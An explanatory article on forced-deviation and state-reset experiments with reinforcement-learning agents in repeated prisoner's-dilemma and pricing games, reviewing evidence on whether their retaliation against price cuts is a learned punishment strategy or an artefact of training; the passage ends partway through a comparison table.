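# Forced-deviation and state-reset experiments on agents trained in repeated games

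## What forced deviations and state resets are meant to show

Forced-deviation and state-reset experiments test artificial agents that have learned by trial and error to play the same game against each other repeatedly. In a forced deviation, a researcher lets two trained agents play, overrides one agent's move for one or more rounds, then hands back control and records what both do next. In a state reset, the researcher puts the agents in a chosen situation and lets them play on. Economists run these tests mostly on pricing algorithms, to find out whether high prices depend on a threat of retaliation. Other researchers run them on agents in trading games and in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do.

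Researchers interfere with play because they can't tell from steady cooperation alone what sustains it. Two agents that cooperate in every round may each have a policy of retaliating against defection, or they may cooperate no matter what the other does. The record of play is the same in both cases as long as neither agent defects.

### The game and its policies

The simplest setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the version used here, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns a player more in that round (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the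 only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Game theorists compare long streams of payoffs by discounting them. A payoff that arrives *t* rounds from now is multiplied by δ^t, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. If mutual cooperation pays 3 per round and δ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which sums to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether the 0.9 represents impatience or the chance that the game continues for another round.

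A policy is an agent's rule for choosing a move in each state, and the state is whatever information that choice depends on. With one period of memory, the state is the pair of moves from the previous round: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the agent's own move written first. A deterministic policy fixes one move for each of these four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. Usui and Ueda (2021) examine all 16 in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*. The example below needs only four of these policies.

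| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov (win-stay-lose-shift) | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if they made different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the textbook form of grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. Grim trigger needs to remember only the previous round, because after its first retaliation the agent sees its own defection there and defects again. All of these except always-cooperate are conditional strategies, meaning policies whose move depends on what the other player did.

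Any two of these policies cooperate forever if they start in CC. CC is then the only on-path state, meaning the only one that arises when the trained agents play undisturbed, and the other three are off-path. Which states are on-path depends on where play starts as well as on the policies. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, which compares trained agents with human players, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found many agents whose table encoded grim trigger but whose play began in a state other than CC. Such an agent defects from the first round on, so they counted it as an always-defector.

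Game theorists knew about the off-path problem long before anyone trained an agent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player facing an opponent who always defects can also always defect, or can adopt the odd policy of defecting unless the opponent cooperated at, say, the fifteenth move. Both policies lead to identical play, and each is a best response (the policy that earns most against the other player's fixed policy). Nash equilibrium does not distinguish between them, because it requires best responses only along the path that play actually takes. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, requires best responses from every point the game could reach. A theorist can impose that requirement, but training does not guarantee that an agent will meet it.

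### One defection, four outcomes

In the next example, two agents with the same policy cooperate for a while, and then one is forced to defect for a single round. After that, both follow their policy again. The table lists the deviator's move first and counts payoffs from the forced round onward. Without the forced defection, each agent would have earned 30.

| Policy of both agents | Moves from the forced round on | Deviator's total | Partner's total |
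|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | DC, CC, CC, CC, … | 32 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| Grim trigger | DC, DD, DD, DD, … | 14 | 9 |
| Pavlov | DC, DD, CC, CC, … | 30.2 | 25.2 |

After the deviation, the always-cooperate pair goes back to cooperating, and the deviator gets 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. In the tit-for-tat pair, each agent copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. The deviator gets 5 in every other round, for a total of 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. In the grim pair, both agents defect in every later round, and the deviator gets 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.

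In the Pavlov pair, a forced defection slightly raises the deviator's total payoff, even though the response probably looks like a proportionate punishment to most people. After the forced defection, the two agents' last moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both cooperate again and continue to do so. The deviator gains 2 in the forced round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next (1 instead of 3), but the loss comes a round later, so it counts for only 1.8. The deviator's total is 5 + 0.9 + 24.3 = 30.2, compared with 30 from uninterrupted cooperation.

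At these payoffs, two Pavlov players are not in equilibrium however patient they are. Write T for the lone defector's payoff, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Usui and Ueda show that a Pavlov pair is in equilibrium only if the discount factor δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), which here is 2/2 = 1, and δ is always below 1. Grim trigger only needs δ above (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5. Usui and Ueda's own simulations use payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, which lower the Pavlov threshold to two-thirds. At δ = 0.9, a Pavlov player who defects once in that game earns a discounted total of 39.3, against 40 for cooperating throughout. The sequence of moves is the same in both games, but the punishment deters defection only in the second, so the moves alone can't show whether a punishment is a deterrent.

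The example shows that whether the partner responds, whether cooperation returns, and whether the deviation is profitable are separate questions. The always-cooperate pair returns to cooperation without any response from the partner. In the tit-for-tat pair, the partner's response makes the deviation unprofitable, but steady cooperation never returns. Economists use the term reward-punishment scheme only for a pair of strategies that sustains cooperation by making deviation unprofitable, so a dip in cooperation followed by a recovery does not by itself qualify.

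The sequence also depends on what the deviator does once it has control again. If the deviator in the tit-for-tat pair had gone back to cooperating, the partner would have retaliated once and then cooperated again. The deviator would have ended with 5 + 0 + 24.3 = 29.3, more than the 26.3 from the endless exchange. As Usui and Ueda explain, two tit-for-tat players are not in general an equilibrium of mutual learning, essentially because copying the other player after a defection is a mistake. The endless retaliation results from both policies, so it should not be read as a property of the partner's policy alone.

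### How training fills in a policy

The agents in these experiments learn their policies through reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to the payoffs that follow it. Much of the work on pricing and on the prisoner's dilemma uses Q-learning, a simple variety. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each move. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted total payoff from making move *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. With one period of memory, the prisoner's dilemma needs a table of four rows and two columns. The agent's policy is to pick the move with the higher entry in each row.

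After each round the agent revises the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × best entry in the next state's row]

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, both agents have just cooperated in state CC, and the entry for cooperating there is 20, the highest in its row. The new entry is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.9 × 20) = 20.15, and every other entry in the table stays the same. Many more rounds of mutual cooperation would move the entry towards 30.

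An agent that always took its currently preferred move would learn very little about the alternatives, so the programmer makes it explore by picking a move at random with some probability ε. In the standard design, ε falls over time as ε = e^(−βt). *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the starting point for most of this literature, mainly used β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, an agent still picks at random about 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, and less than 2 per cent of the time after a million.

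The table starts with an arbitrary number in every cell, so the finished policy has a move even for states that never came up in training. That move depends only on which of the row's two starting numbers was higher, or on a tie-breaking rule if they were equal. Once exploration has faded, off-path states stop coming up, so their entries no longer change.

### The procedure

Details vary from study to study, but a forced-deviation experiment generally runs like this.

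1. Train the two agents together until their policies stop changing. Calvano and colleagues required 100,000 periods in a row without a change in either agent's preferred action in any state. Kasberger and colleagues required 100 million.
2. Freeze the policies. Learning and exploration are both off from here on.
3. Let play settle into its attractor, the state or cycle of states to which the two frozen policies return and where they stay.
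4. Override one agent's action, usually for one period.
5. Release it, so that its own policy chooses again from the next period.
6. Record the actions and payoffs of both agents until play settles again.
7. Compare the result with what the same pair would have done undisturbed.

Freezing learning matters because an agent that kept learning might work out a response to the defection during the test. The record would then mix behavior learned in training with behavior learned during the test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, compare training and testing to fitting a statistical model and then checking it on fresh data, and they take every measurement with learning off.

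The comparison in the last step is easy when frozen policies are deterministic, because undisturbed play is perfectly predictable and any difference from it comes from the override. If a pair has settled into a cycle, though, the result may depend on where in the cycle the override falls, so Calvano and colleagues start a deviation from every point of the cycle and average the results. The recording window has to be long enough to show whether play returns to its earlier pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso record from five periods before the forced move to forty after it.

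In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can deviate from cooperation for one round in only one way. In a pricing game with fifteen possible prices, it can deviate in fourteen ways, so the researcher has to choose one. Researchers usually choose the price that would earn the most in that period, given the rival's price.

In small games, researchers can read an agent's policy directly from the table in the computer's memory, as Kasberger and colleagues do for policies with one-period memory. The pricing game of Calvano and colleagues is larger, with 225 states and fifteen possible prices in each. They note that they know exactly what their algorithms would do in any circumstances but lack a way to describe it, because the policies are complicated and differ a great deal from one training run to the next. A forced deviation summarizes a policy by its response to one well-chosen situation. Agents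 built on neural networks have no table to read, so forcing a deviation may be the only practical way to find out how they would respond.

### Forced deviations and state resets

A forced deviation only visits states that follow from one agent's departure, so it can't distinguish policies that differ only in other states. Neither the always-cooperate pair nor the tit-for-tat pair above reached DD. Suppose a policy is identical to tit-for-tat except that it cooperates after DD. After one forced defection, two agents with this policy alternate forever, exactly as a tit-for-tat pair does, with the same total of 26.3. If both pairs are instead reset to DD, the tit-for-tat agents keep defecting, while the others return to cooperation in the next round.

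That second test is a state reset. It doesn't depend on a path from ordinary play, so it can reach states that arise only when both agents depart from cooperation at the same moment. In a small game, the researcher can start from every state in turn and map where each one leads. The tit-for-tat pair has three attractors (steady cooperation, steady defection and alternating defection), the grim pair has two, and the Pavlov pair has one, since every state leads back to CC within two rounds.

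The share of states that a single forced deviation can reach directly shrinks quickly as the game grows. From a constant pair of prices on a fifteen-by-fifteen grid, overriding one agent for one period can lead directly to 28 other states, fourteen for each agent. The remaining 196 require both prices to change, and later play may or may not pass through some of them. Calvano and colleagues therefore supplemented their forced price cuts by tracing play from every possible starting state, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same for each of their trained pairs.

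A forced deviation tests whether cheating pays, because it makes one agent depart from its policy while the other follows its own. Resetting the agents to a remote state reveals little about this, since a single cheat might never lead there. Resets are more useful for studying how the pair behaves overall, in particular whether cooperation returns from only a few nearby states or from almost any state.

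Research on single agents had drawn a similar distinction. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide states into those an agent reaches by following its own policy, those it could reach under some other policy, and those it could not reach at all. They propose making an agent take a few off-policy actions before returning control to it, which resembles a forced deviation, and directly changing the environment's state, which resembles a reset. In a two-player game, the states an agent can reach also depend on its partner. For example, if the partner always cooperates, no policy can take the agent from CC to DD.

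### Learned and kept, or incidental

When a forced defection draws retaliation, the question behind all of these experiments is whether training produced and kept that response or the frozen policy merely happens to defect in that state. Disagreements about the experiments are mostly about this question.

A retained strategy is a conditional response that the agent learned from states it met in training and still has when training ends. Incidental generalization is a response in a state the agent did not train on. If the agent stores its values in a table, this response comes from the initial values. In a neural network, it comes from extrapolation, because an adjustment made for one state also changes the output for others, and distinguishing it from a retained strategy requires separate tests.

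A record of undisturbed play, however long, cannot show what agents would do in states they never reach. A million rounds of mutual cooperation show only that each agent plays C in state CC. Eight of the sixteen possible policies do that, so 64 combinations of policies fit the record equally well. For a pair of pricing agents that has settled on constant prices, the record covers one of 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that real market data have the same limitation, because they only show how one grouping of algorithms behaves along the path it took.

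A forced deviation fills in some of the missing rows but doesn't show how the moves got there. Moves left to chance can look like learned punishment. Suppose training has fixed a C after CC in both agents and left each of the other three rows to a coin toss. No agent has then learned anything about punishment, yet in half of all such pairs the partner will answer a forced defection by defecting. One pair in sixteen will reproduce the full Pavlov sequence, a round of mutual defection followed by lasting cooperation.

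Too little experience can also lead an agent to learn what looks like a conditional strategy. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of only 0.2 against a partner with a fixed grim-trigger policy. At that discount factor the best response is to defect always, because defecting after CC is worth 6.25 and cooperating is worth 5.25. The agent learned grim trigger anyway, so a test would have found what looked like a textbook conditional strategy. Once the agent had defected, the partner never cooperated again, so CC never recurred and the entry for defecting after CC received a single update. With a learning rate of 0.2, that update moved the entry only a fifth of the way from its starting value of zero to its target. When Usui and Ueda gave the partner a 1 per cent chance of playing the wrong move, CC recurred, the entry received more updates, and the agent learned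 to defect always, as the theory predicts.

It therefore matters how often, and when, agents visit off-path states in training. Calvano and colleagues chose their exploration rate so that random choice alone would visit each table entry about twenty times. With α at 0.15, twenty updates reduce the direct weight of the initial value to about 4 per cent, so on average the entries reflect more than their initial values. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who use a similar set-up, give a less favourable account. They say that as exploration fades, visits concentrate around the path that play has settled on, and off-path entries keep their initial values or reflect only a few samples.

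The timing partly reconciles these descriptions. A random visit to an entry requires both agents' previous moves and the agent's present one to be random, so its probability falls with the cube of ε. At the exploration rate of Calvano and colleagues, half of such visits happen within roughly the first 58,000 periods, when each agent still chooses at random at least 79 per cent of the time. Frick (2026) explains in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the best response to a rival that prices at random cannot be a collusive strategy, because such a rival doesn't punish anything. He argues that this is why agents need something like a million periods to converge, although about 67,500 would be enough to visit every entry twenty times.

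In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a partner that tosses a coin earns 3 a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, whatever happened in the round before. Early training therefore pushes every row of the table towards D. If the agents later settle into cooperation and the CD row rarely comes up again, its old D may survive and look just like retaliation under a forced deviation. This response came from training and lasted, but the agent learned it as part of defecting everywhere, so it doesn't fit either definition well. To recognise it, a researcher would have to know when the entry last changed and how the partner was playing at the time.

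Evaluators can know which states an agent visited in training only if someone logged the training run. Witty and colleagues note that evaluators may have the training environment without the training episodes, and may then test an agent on states they wrongly assume are new to it.

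## The case that the response is a learned punishment strategy

The best-known evidence that training can produce a punishment strategy comes from the 2020 pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues, who brought the forced deviation into research on algorithmic pricing. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, credits them with this but also mentions a precursor, a "Nash test" that Xie and Chen ran on simulated retailers in 2004.

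Calvano and colleagues needed such a test because economists don't treat high prices alone as collusion. Two agents may keep prices high because each would lose money by undercutting the other, or because neither has discovered that undercutting pays. An earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak showed that the two are easy to confuse. Its agents kept output low, and therefore prices high, most of all when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past moves, so a threat of retaliation could not have deterred them from producing more.

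### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar products, and each firm's Q-learning agent sets its price each period. A unit costs 1 to make. Customers buy one product or neither, so an agent that lowers its price wins some customers from its rival and some who would otherwise have bought nothing. If each firm maximised its profit for a single period, taking the other's price as given, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

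The agents choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They remember both prices from the previous period, so each table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 separate pairs, which they call sessions, and measured the outcome as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

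The trained pairs averaged a gain of 0.85, where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. In 64 per cent of sessions both prices ended up constant, though often not equal. In the rest, the agents cycled through prices, usually over two periods.

### What follows a forced price cut

The researchers froze the policies, then forced one agent to charge, for one period, the price that would earn it the most given its rival's current price. The rival cut its own price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back gradually, and the punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. A forced cut lasting five periods led to a similar pattern.

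The most common outcome among pairs that ended with equal prices was a price of 1.78, at which each agent earns about 0.32 per period under the paper's demand formula. The most profitable one-period price cut, to about 1.62, raises the cheating agent's profit by roughly a tenth, to about 0.35. In the next period the rival drops its price by 13 per cent, to about 1.55, and the cheating agent's profits stay below their old level until prices recover.

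On average, a deviation reduced the cheater's discounted profits by 3–4 per cent. At this discount factor, a constant stream of profits is worth 20 periods' profit, so the loss equals 60 to 80 per cent of one period's profit, several times what the cheater gained from the price cut. Calvano and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of deviations were unprofitable. Their detailed tables cover pairs that had settled on the same price; the figure for the whole experiment, given in the online appendix, is 93.6 per cent.

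### Overshooting

Calvano and colleagues' most direct argument that the response is a punishment comes from small price cuts. When the researchers force one agent of the 1.78 pair down by a single step, to 1.74, both agents drop to about 1.55 in the next period. If the pair were just a stable system returning to rest after a disturbance, one would expect prices to move back up towards 1.78. After the deepest possible forced cut, to 1.43, the rival again drops to about 1.55, while the cheater raises its price to roughly the same level. The researchers call the further fall after a small cut "overshooting", and argue that it would be hard to explain as a mechanical return to rest but makes sense as part of a punishment.

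The cheater's next move also supports this view. When it regains control, it cuts its price further, although the only prices it can see are its own 1.74 and the rival's 1.78. Those prices give it no reason to cut again unless its policy already takes the rival's reaction into account. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the cheater is at least anticipating the punishment.

Researchers dispute whether overshooting is enough to identify a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar drop after a forced price rise, even though raising a price doesn't undercut any competitor.

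The authors also compared the severity of the response with profits across many combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. Profit gains were higher where rivals cut their prices more after a deviation, with a correlation of 0.76. The authors take this as a further sign of genuine collusion, but part of the correlation may be arithmetic. Rivals cut by about 10 per cent from a price of 1.70 and by about 17 per cent from 1.89, and both cuts end at around 1.55. If the response tends to lead to the same low price wherever it starts, pairs with higher prices will show bigger cuts whether or not the cuts keep their prices high.

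### Could untrained rows explain the response?

A serious objection is that the low prices may come from rows of the table that the agents never properly learned. Calvano and colleagues initially filled every row with the average profit each price would earn against a rival that prices at random. Under their demand formula, the best price in such a row is about 1.58, so an agent that had learned nothing about a state would charge that price there. If the pair had settled at 1.78, this would look like a retaliatory cut of 11 per cent, and after a small deviation it would even fall below the deviator's price.

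The online appendix makes this explanation less likely. Calvano and colleagues repeated the training with random initial values, so an untouched row was equally likely to favour any of the 15 prices. Those prices average 1.70, only about 4 per cent below 1.78. After a forced deviation, however, the rivals cut their prices by 11 per cent on average, close to the 13 per cent in the main experiment, and 85 per cent of deviations lost money. With several other sets of initial values, rivals cut their prices by 10 to 12 per cent each time.

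These checks don't rule out that the response is left over from early training, when every row drifts towards the best reply to a random rival. To replace what they learned then, the agents need to experience deviations after high prices have set in.

Exploration probably gives the agents a good deal of experience with deviations. Sessions in the main experiment took more than 1.5 million periods on average. Suppose a pair has settled on its final prices after a million periods, when each agent still picks at random about 2 per cent of the time. Over the next half a million periods, each agent will make about 4,000 random picks, or more than 250 for each of the 15 prices. Its rival will therefore meet every one-period deviation hundreds of times. The rival will nearly always respond with the price it currently prefers, and will pick at random only about three times in total after each deviation.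 So the rival learns a lot about what its retaliation leads to, but very little about what would happen if it left its price alone.

The form of the punishment also suggests that exploration shaped it. Grim trigger, the textbook punishment, never appeared in these experiments. Calvano and colleagues explain that an exploring agent would sooner or later defect by accident, and both agents would then be stuck with low prices until further joint exploration got them out. Cooperation can therefore last while agents explore only if it can restart after a defection. The pattern is closer to the economist Dilip Abreu's "stick-and-carrot" strategies, in which a short, harsh punishment leads back to cooperation, although here the punishment is milder and the return more gradual.

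A more direct control is to run the same test on untrained agents. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared trained Q-learning agents' reactions to price cuts with those of agents whose behaviour depended only on their initial values. If initial values alone had produced the reward-punishment pattern, it would have appeared in the untrained agents as well. The two firms in the study's market change prices at random times, and the study varies the probability that both do so at once. Reward-punishment patterns became more common as this probability rose. Agents that could see the rival's current price still colluded when updates rarely coincided, but agents that saw only its recent average price needed updates to coincide often in order to collude.

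### Patience and memory

If a threat of future losses keeps prices high, prices should fall when agents care little about the future or can't remember what their rival did. Calvano and colleagues tested both predictions. As they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. The 16 per cent figure overstates the remaining effect, because the agents can't choose the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next available price would alone produce a gain of about 12 per cent.

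When the discount factor fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again, contrary to the theory. The researchers think a lower discount factor gives more weight to new experience, so the agents forget more quickly and learn less well while their rival is still exploring.

Agents without memory can't punish a rival because they can't make their price depend on the rival's past price. Calvano and colleagues report in their online appendix that such agents had a profit gain of 18.5 per cent. They argue by elimination that since the agents price almost competitively when this is the only equilibrium, they must have learned something more sophisticated when they don't.

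The argument shows that high prices in this set-up depend on patience and memory, but not exactly how. Remembering one period also changes the learning problem, because it expands the table from 15 entries to 3,375. But when the agents remembered two periods instead of one, the profit gain fell to 57 per cent, and only 44 per cent of the tested deviations lost money. With two periods, the table has more than 750,000 entries, far too many for the same amount of exploration to cover.

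### Starting from every state

Calvano and colleagues also reset each frozen pair to all 225 states in turn. In 92 per cent of sessions, play returned to the long-run prices from every state. In 98 per cent, it failed to return from fewer than three states. The median return took five periods over all sessions and starting states.

In the session that the authors map in detail, prices starting from almost anywhere on the grid first moved towards a region where both were low and about equal, then climbed to the long-run level. The authors read this as a punishment phase followed by renewed cooperation, and note that the agents respond to joint deviations much as they do to individual ones. Across sessions, most paths back to the long-run prices passed through a handful of states.

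These resets show that the recovery after a forced price cut does not depend on the particular cut, but they do not show that either agent has learned to deter anything.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

A test for punishment is useful only if it can also come out negative, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) provide cases in which it does in *Algorithmic collusion*. They call collusion genuine if agents keep prices high because they expect retaliation, and spurious if agents do so because they miss opportunities to earn more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found high prices even among agents that had no memory or cared only about current profits, which seemed to undermine the approach.

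Calvano and colleagues trace the difference to how the agents explore. Their own agents explore by choosing prices at random. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes instead used optimistic initial values, setting every entry in the table higher than anything the agent could earn. This makes the agent explore without random choice. Each price it tries earns less than its entry, so the entry falls until another price has the highest entry, and the agent tries that one. This continues until the entries are in line with actual payoffs. After that, the agent has no reason to retry a price with a low entry, even if the rival has changed its behaviour and the entry is out of date.

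The comparison of the two methods used a simpler market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who pay at most 2. Agents without memory that explored at random nearly always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With optimistic initial values, their prices stayed far higher. The same difference appeared among agents with one period of memory but a discount factor close to zero. Under random exploration, prices rose only with higher discount factors, until the agents earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits.

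As the theory predicts, patient agents that had explored at random punished a forced deviation, but agents with no memory or almost no concern for the future did not. Those agents had kept prices high only because their initial values were optimistic.

The agents without memory add little here, because an agent that charges the same price in every situation can't respond to anything. The impatient agents are a better control, since their tables have a row for every state and could have contained something that looked like retaliation. But they differ from the patient agents in how they explored as well as in patience. To help separate these differences, we can use an experiment from the 2020 paper, in which Calvano and colleagues gave patient agents with memory very high initial values and switched off random exploration. The agents reached 98 per cent of the possible profit gain, rivals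 cut their prices by 12 per cent after a deviation, and 95 per cent of deviations lost money. Optimistic initial values therefore don't prevent punishment when agents are patient and can remember.

Some researchers now assume that the response is a learned punishment strategy. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) describes the policies of colluding Q-learning agents as an implicit "simple penal code", with a normal path of play and a separate punishment path for each player who might deviate. The paper counts an outcome as collusive only if it has such a code, so finding one in every collusive outcome is not new evidence of learned punishment. The empirical support comes from earlier pricing experiments.

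### When agents take turns

Klein found a similar response in a game with a much smaller table, where two firms selling the same product take turns setting prices. Each agent conditions only on the rival's current price, so with seven possible prices the table has 49 entries. In runs of 500,000 periods, random choices by both agents alone update each entry around 180 times, compared with about 20 in the larger game, so poorly explored rows are less of a worry.

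In 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs, the agents ended in an equilibrium with prices above the competitive level, and in 241 of these they earned the highest possible joint profit. Klein then forced a deviation in those 241 runs. The price spiralled downwards, the deviating agent lost more than it had gained, and the price returned to the monopoly level within a few periods.

The deviating agent's loss is expected, because Klein had selected runs in which each agent was already playing a best response and so could not gain by deviating. The test also shows how the loss comes about. In each run, prices stayed low for several periods and then jumped back all at once. The jumps came at different times, so the average across runs rose gradually.

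With 25 possible prices, the agents hardly ever reached an equilibrium. They usually undercut each other in small steps until one of them, always the same one in a given run, raised its price sharply and the cycle began again.

### How neural networks learn to punish and recover

Frick looked for punishment in agents that use neural networks and can charge any price within a range. The agents learn by soft actor-critic, in which one network chooses prices and another estimates how profitable they are. The method updates its estimates for many similar prices at once, so it needs far fewer periods than one that stores its estimates in a table. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents, froze copies of their policies at several points during training and forced each agent in turn to make the most profitable one-period price cut.

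| Periods of training | Share of tested deviations that did not pay |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% |
| 20,000 | 32% |
| 30,000 | 29% |
| 40,000 | 31% |
| 50,000 | 36% |

The share was high at 10,000 periods because prices were still close to the competitive level, where a cheater has little to gain, and not because agents had already learned to punish. It fell with further training, then rose again as some agents learned to support high prices with punishments. This fits the point that an agent can't learn to collude with a rival that still prices at random. However, the rise from 29 to 36 per cent is small, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap.

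In the runs where cheating was unprofitable, Frick found a punishment lasting one period, followed by a gradual recovery. The agents remember only the last pair of prices, so they can't track how long a punishment has lasted. They return to high prices in matching steps. When both have just charged the same low price, each responds with a slightly higher one. The recovery continues only if both do this, so that their prices match again at the new level and lead to the next increase.

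Prices don't always recover after a deviation. In a run that Frick examined closely, they recovered after small deviations, but larger ones sent both agents to a second resting point near the competitive price, where they stayed. That pair punished large deviations more like grim trigger than like the temporary price wars of the Q-learning agents.

Reward-punishment schemes are much less common here than in the Q-learning experiments. Nearly two-thirds of the tested deviations were profitable at the end of training, although the gains were usually tiny. In about a fifth of the simulations with profitable deviations, the agents punished the deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. Agents trained with a different method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods and charged high prices whatever the rival did.

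Each of Frick's agents trains on a store of its 100,000 most recent experiences. Agents that had learned a reward-punishment scheme by 50,000 periods tended to keep it in longer runs, until their store contained only identical experiences of undisturbed play.

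## The case that the same response appears without a punishment strategy

The forced deviations described so far were nearly all price cuts. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that an aggressive price war also follows when an agent raises its price. This is odd if the price war serves to deter cheating, because raising a price harms only the agent that does it. If two agents have settled at 1.78 in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, and one raises its price to the monopoly level of about 1.92 for one period, its own profit falls by about a fifth and its rival's rises by about a fifth, so the rival has no reason to discourage the increase.

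Epivent and Lambin also found agents that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those outcomes. When the price grid was shifted below the competitive level, agents punished moves back up towards that level. Economic theory permits this, as they accept, because the threat of punishment can sustain a bad outcome as well as a good one if an agent would earn less by leaving it than by staying. But nobody has documented a human cartel that behaves this way.

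Grim trigger, the textbook punishment strategy, also reacts to any departure. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a pricing version in which each firm charges the collusive price if both firms charged it last period, and the competitive price otherwise. The response is the same whichever firm deviated and whether it raised or lowered its price. The rule doesn't need to distinguish these cases, because if both firms follow it, neither ever raises its price by accident, and they never lose profits to the price war that would follow.

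Agents that explore sometimes raise their prices by accident. Five of the fifteen available prices lie above 1.78, so a third of all random picks are price rises, and the agents lose profit in the price wars that follow. They may still not learn to ignore rises, because once both agents respond to a rise by cutting prices, neither gains by keeping only its own price high, and late in training they almost never try it. A punishment that doesn't distinguish rises from cuts could therefore survive training, as could a policy that happens to prescribe low prices almost everywhere off the path. The price wars after rises are evidence against the idea that agents recognise cheating as such, but they don't show which of these two explanations is right.

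### Repeating the experiment on 1,024 pairs

In their 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same game, in eight batches of 128 runs with different random seeds, and then froze the policies. Each run lasted two million periods, whether or not the policies had stopped changing, and play restarted from a random state every 10,000 periods. The 200 restarts per run were fewer than the number of states, so they probably added little off-path experience. The researchers also trained five more pairs without restarts and with the original stopping rule, and their main findings still held.

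They first reproduced the original result. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.30 on average from a starting level of 1.775. In 1,006 pairs, play went back to the earlier prices or the earlier cycle, after 4.7 periods on average.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, had raised a doubt about the 2020 experiment because Calvano and colleagues mostly reported averages over sessions. An average can look like a punishment even if many individual pairs do something quite different. These counts also resolve that doubt, since nearly every pair in the audit shows the pattern.

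Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one agent up to the monopoly price. The rival dropped its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and play returned as before. The reaction was slightly rarer than after a cut (94 per cent of pairs against 99) and slightly milder, since the rival dropped to about 1.47 on average after a cut. The researchers conclude that the response does not depend at all on the direction of the deviation. That is a little too strong given these numbers, but the two responses are very similar.

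### Why play comes back

The audit's most important finding concerns the return to high prices. With one period of memory, both agents see the same two prices from the previous period. Frozen policies are deterministic, so each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. Only 225 pairs exist, so at least one must repeat within 226 periods, and play then repeats whatever followed that pair the first time. Two frozen agents therefore always end up in a cycle, which may be a single pair of constant prices, no matter what their tables contain.

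Whether a disturbed pair returns to its previous cycle depends on how many attractors the two policies have. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced play from all 225 states and found that 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89 per cent) have only one attractor. Similarly, Calvano and colleagues saw play return from every starting point in 92 per cent of sessions. In a pair with one attractor, high prices come back after a price cut, a price rise, or any simultaneous change by both agents. The researcher could predict this return from the agents' tables before forcing a deviation.

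Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that play after a price cut therefore cannot differ from play after a price rise. This doesn't follow, because a single attractor determines where play ends but not the route there, which includes the price war.

### What training added

Because some kind of return may be guaranteed, the researchers tested how often it would happen by chance. They filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers from the same range as the trained values, then ran the forced deviation on each pair from five starting points.

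| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair, on average | 1.13 | 3.39 |
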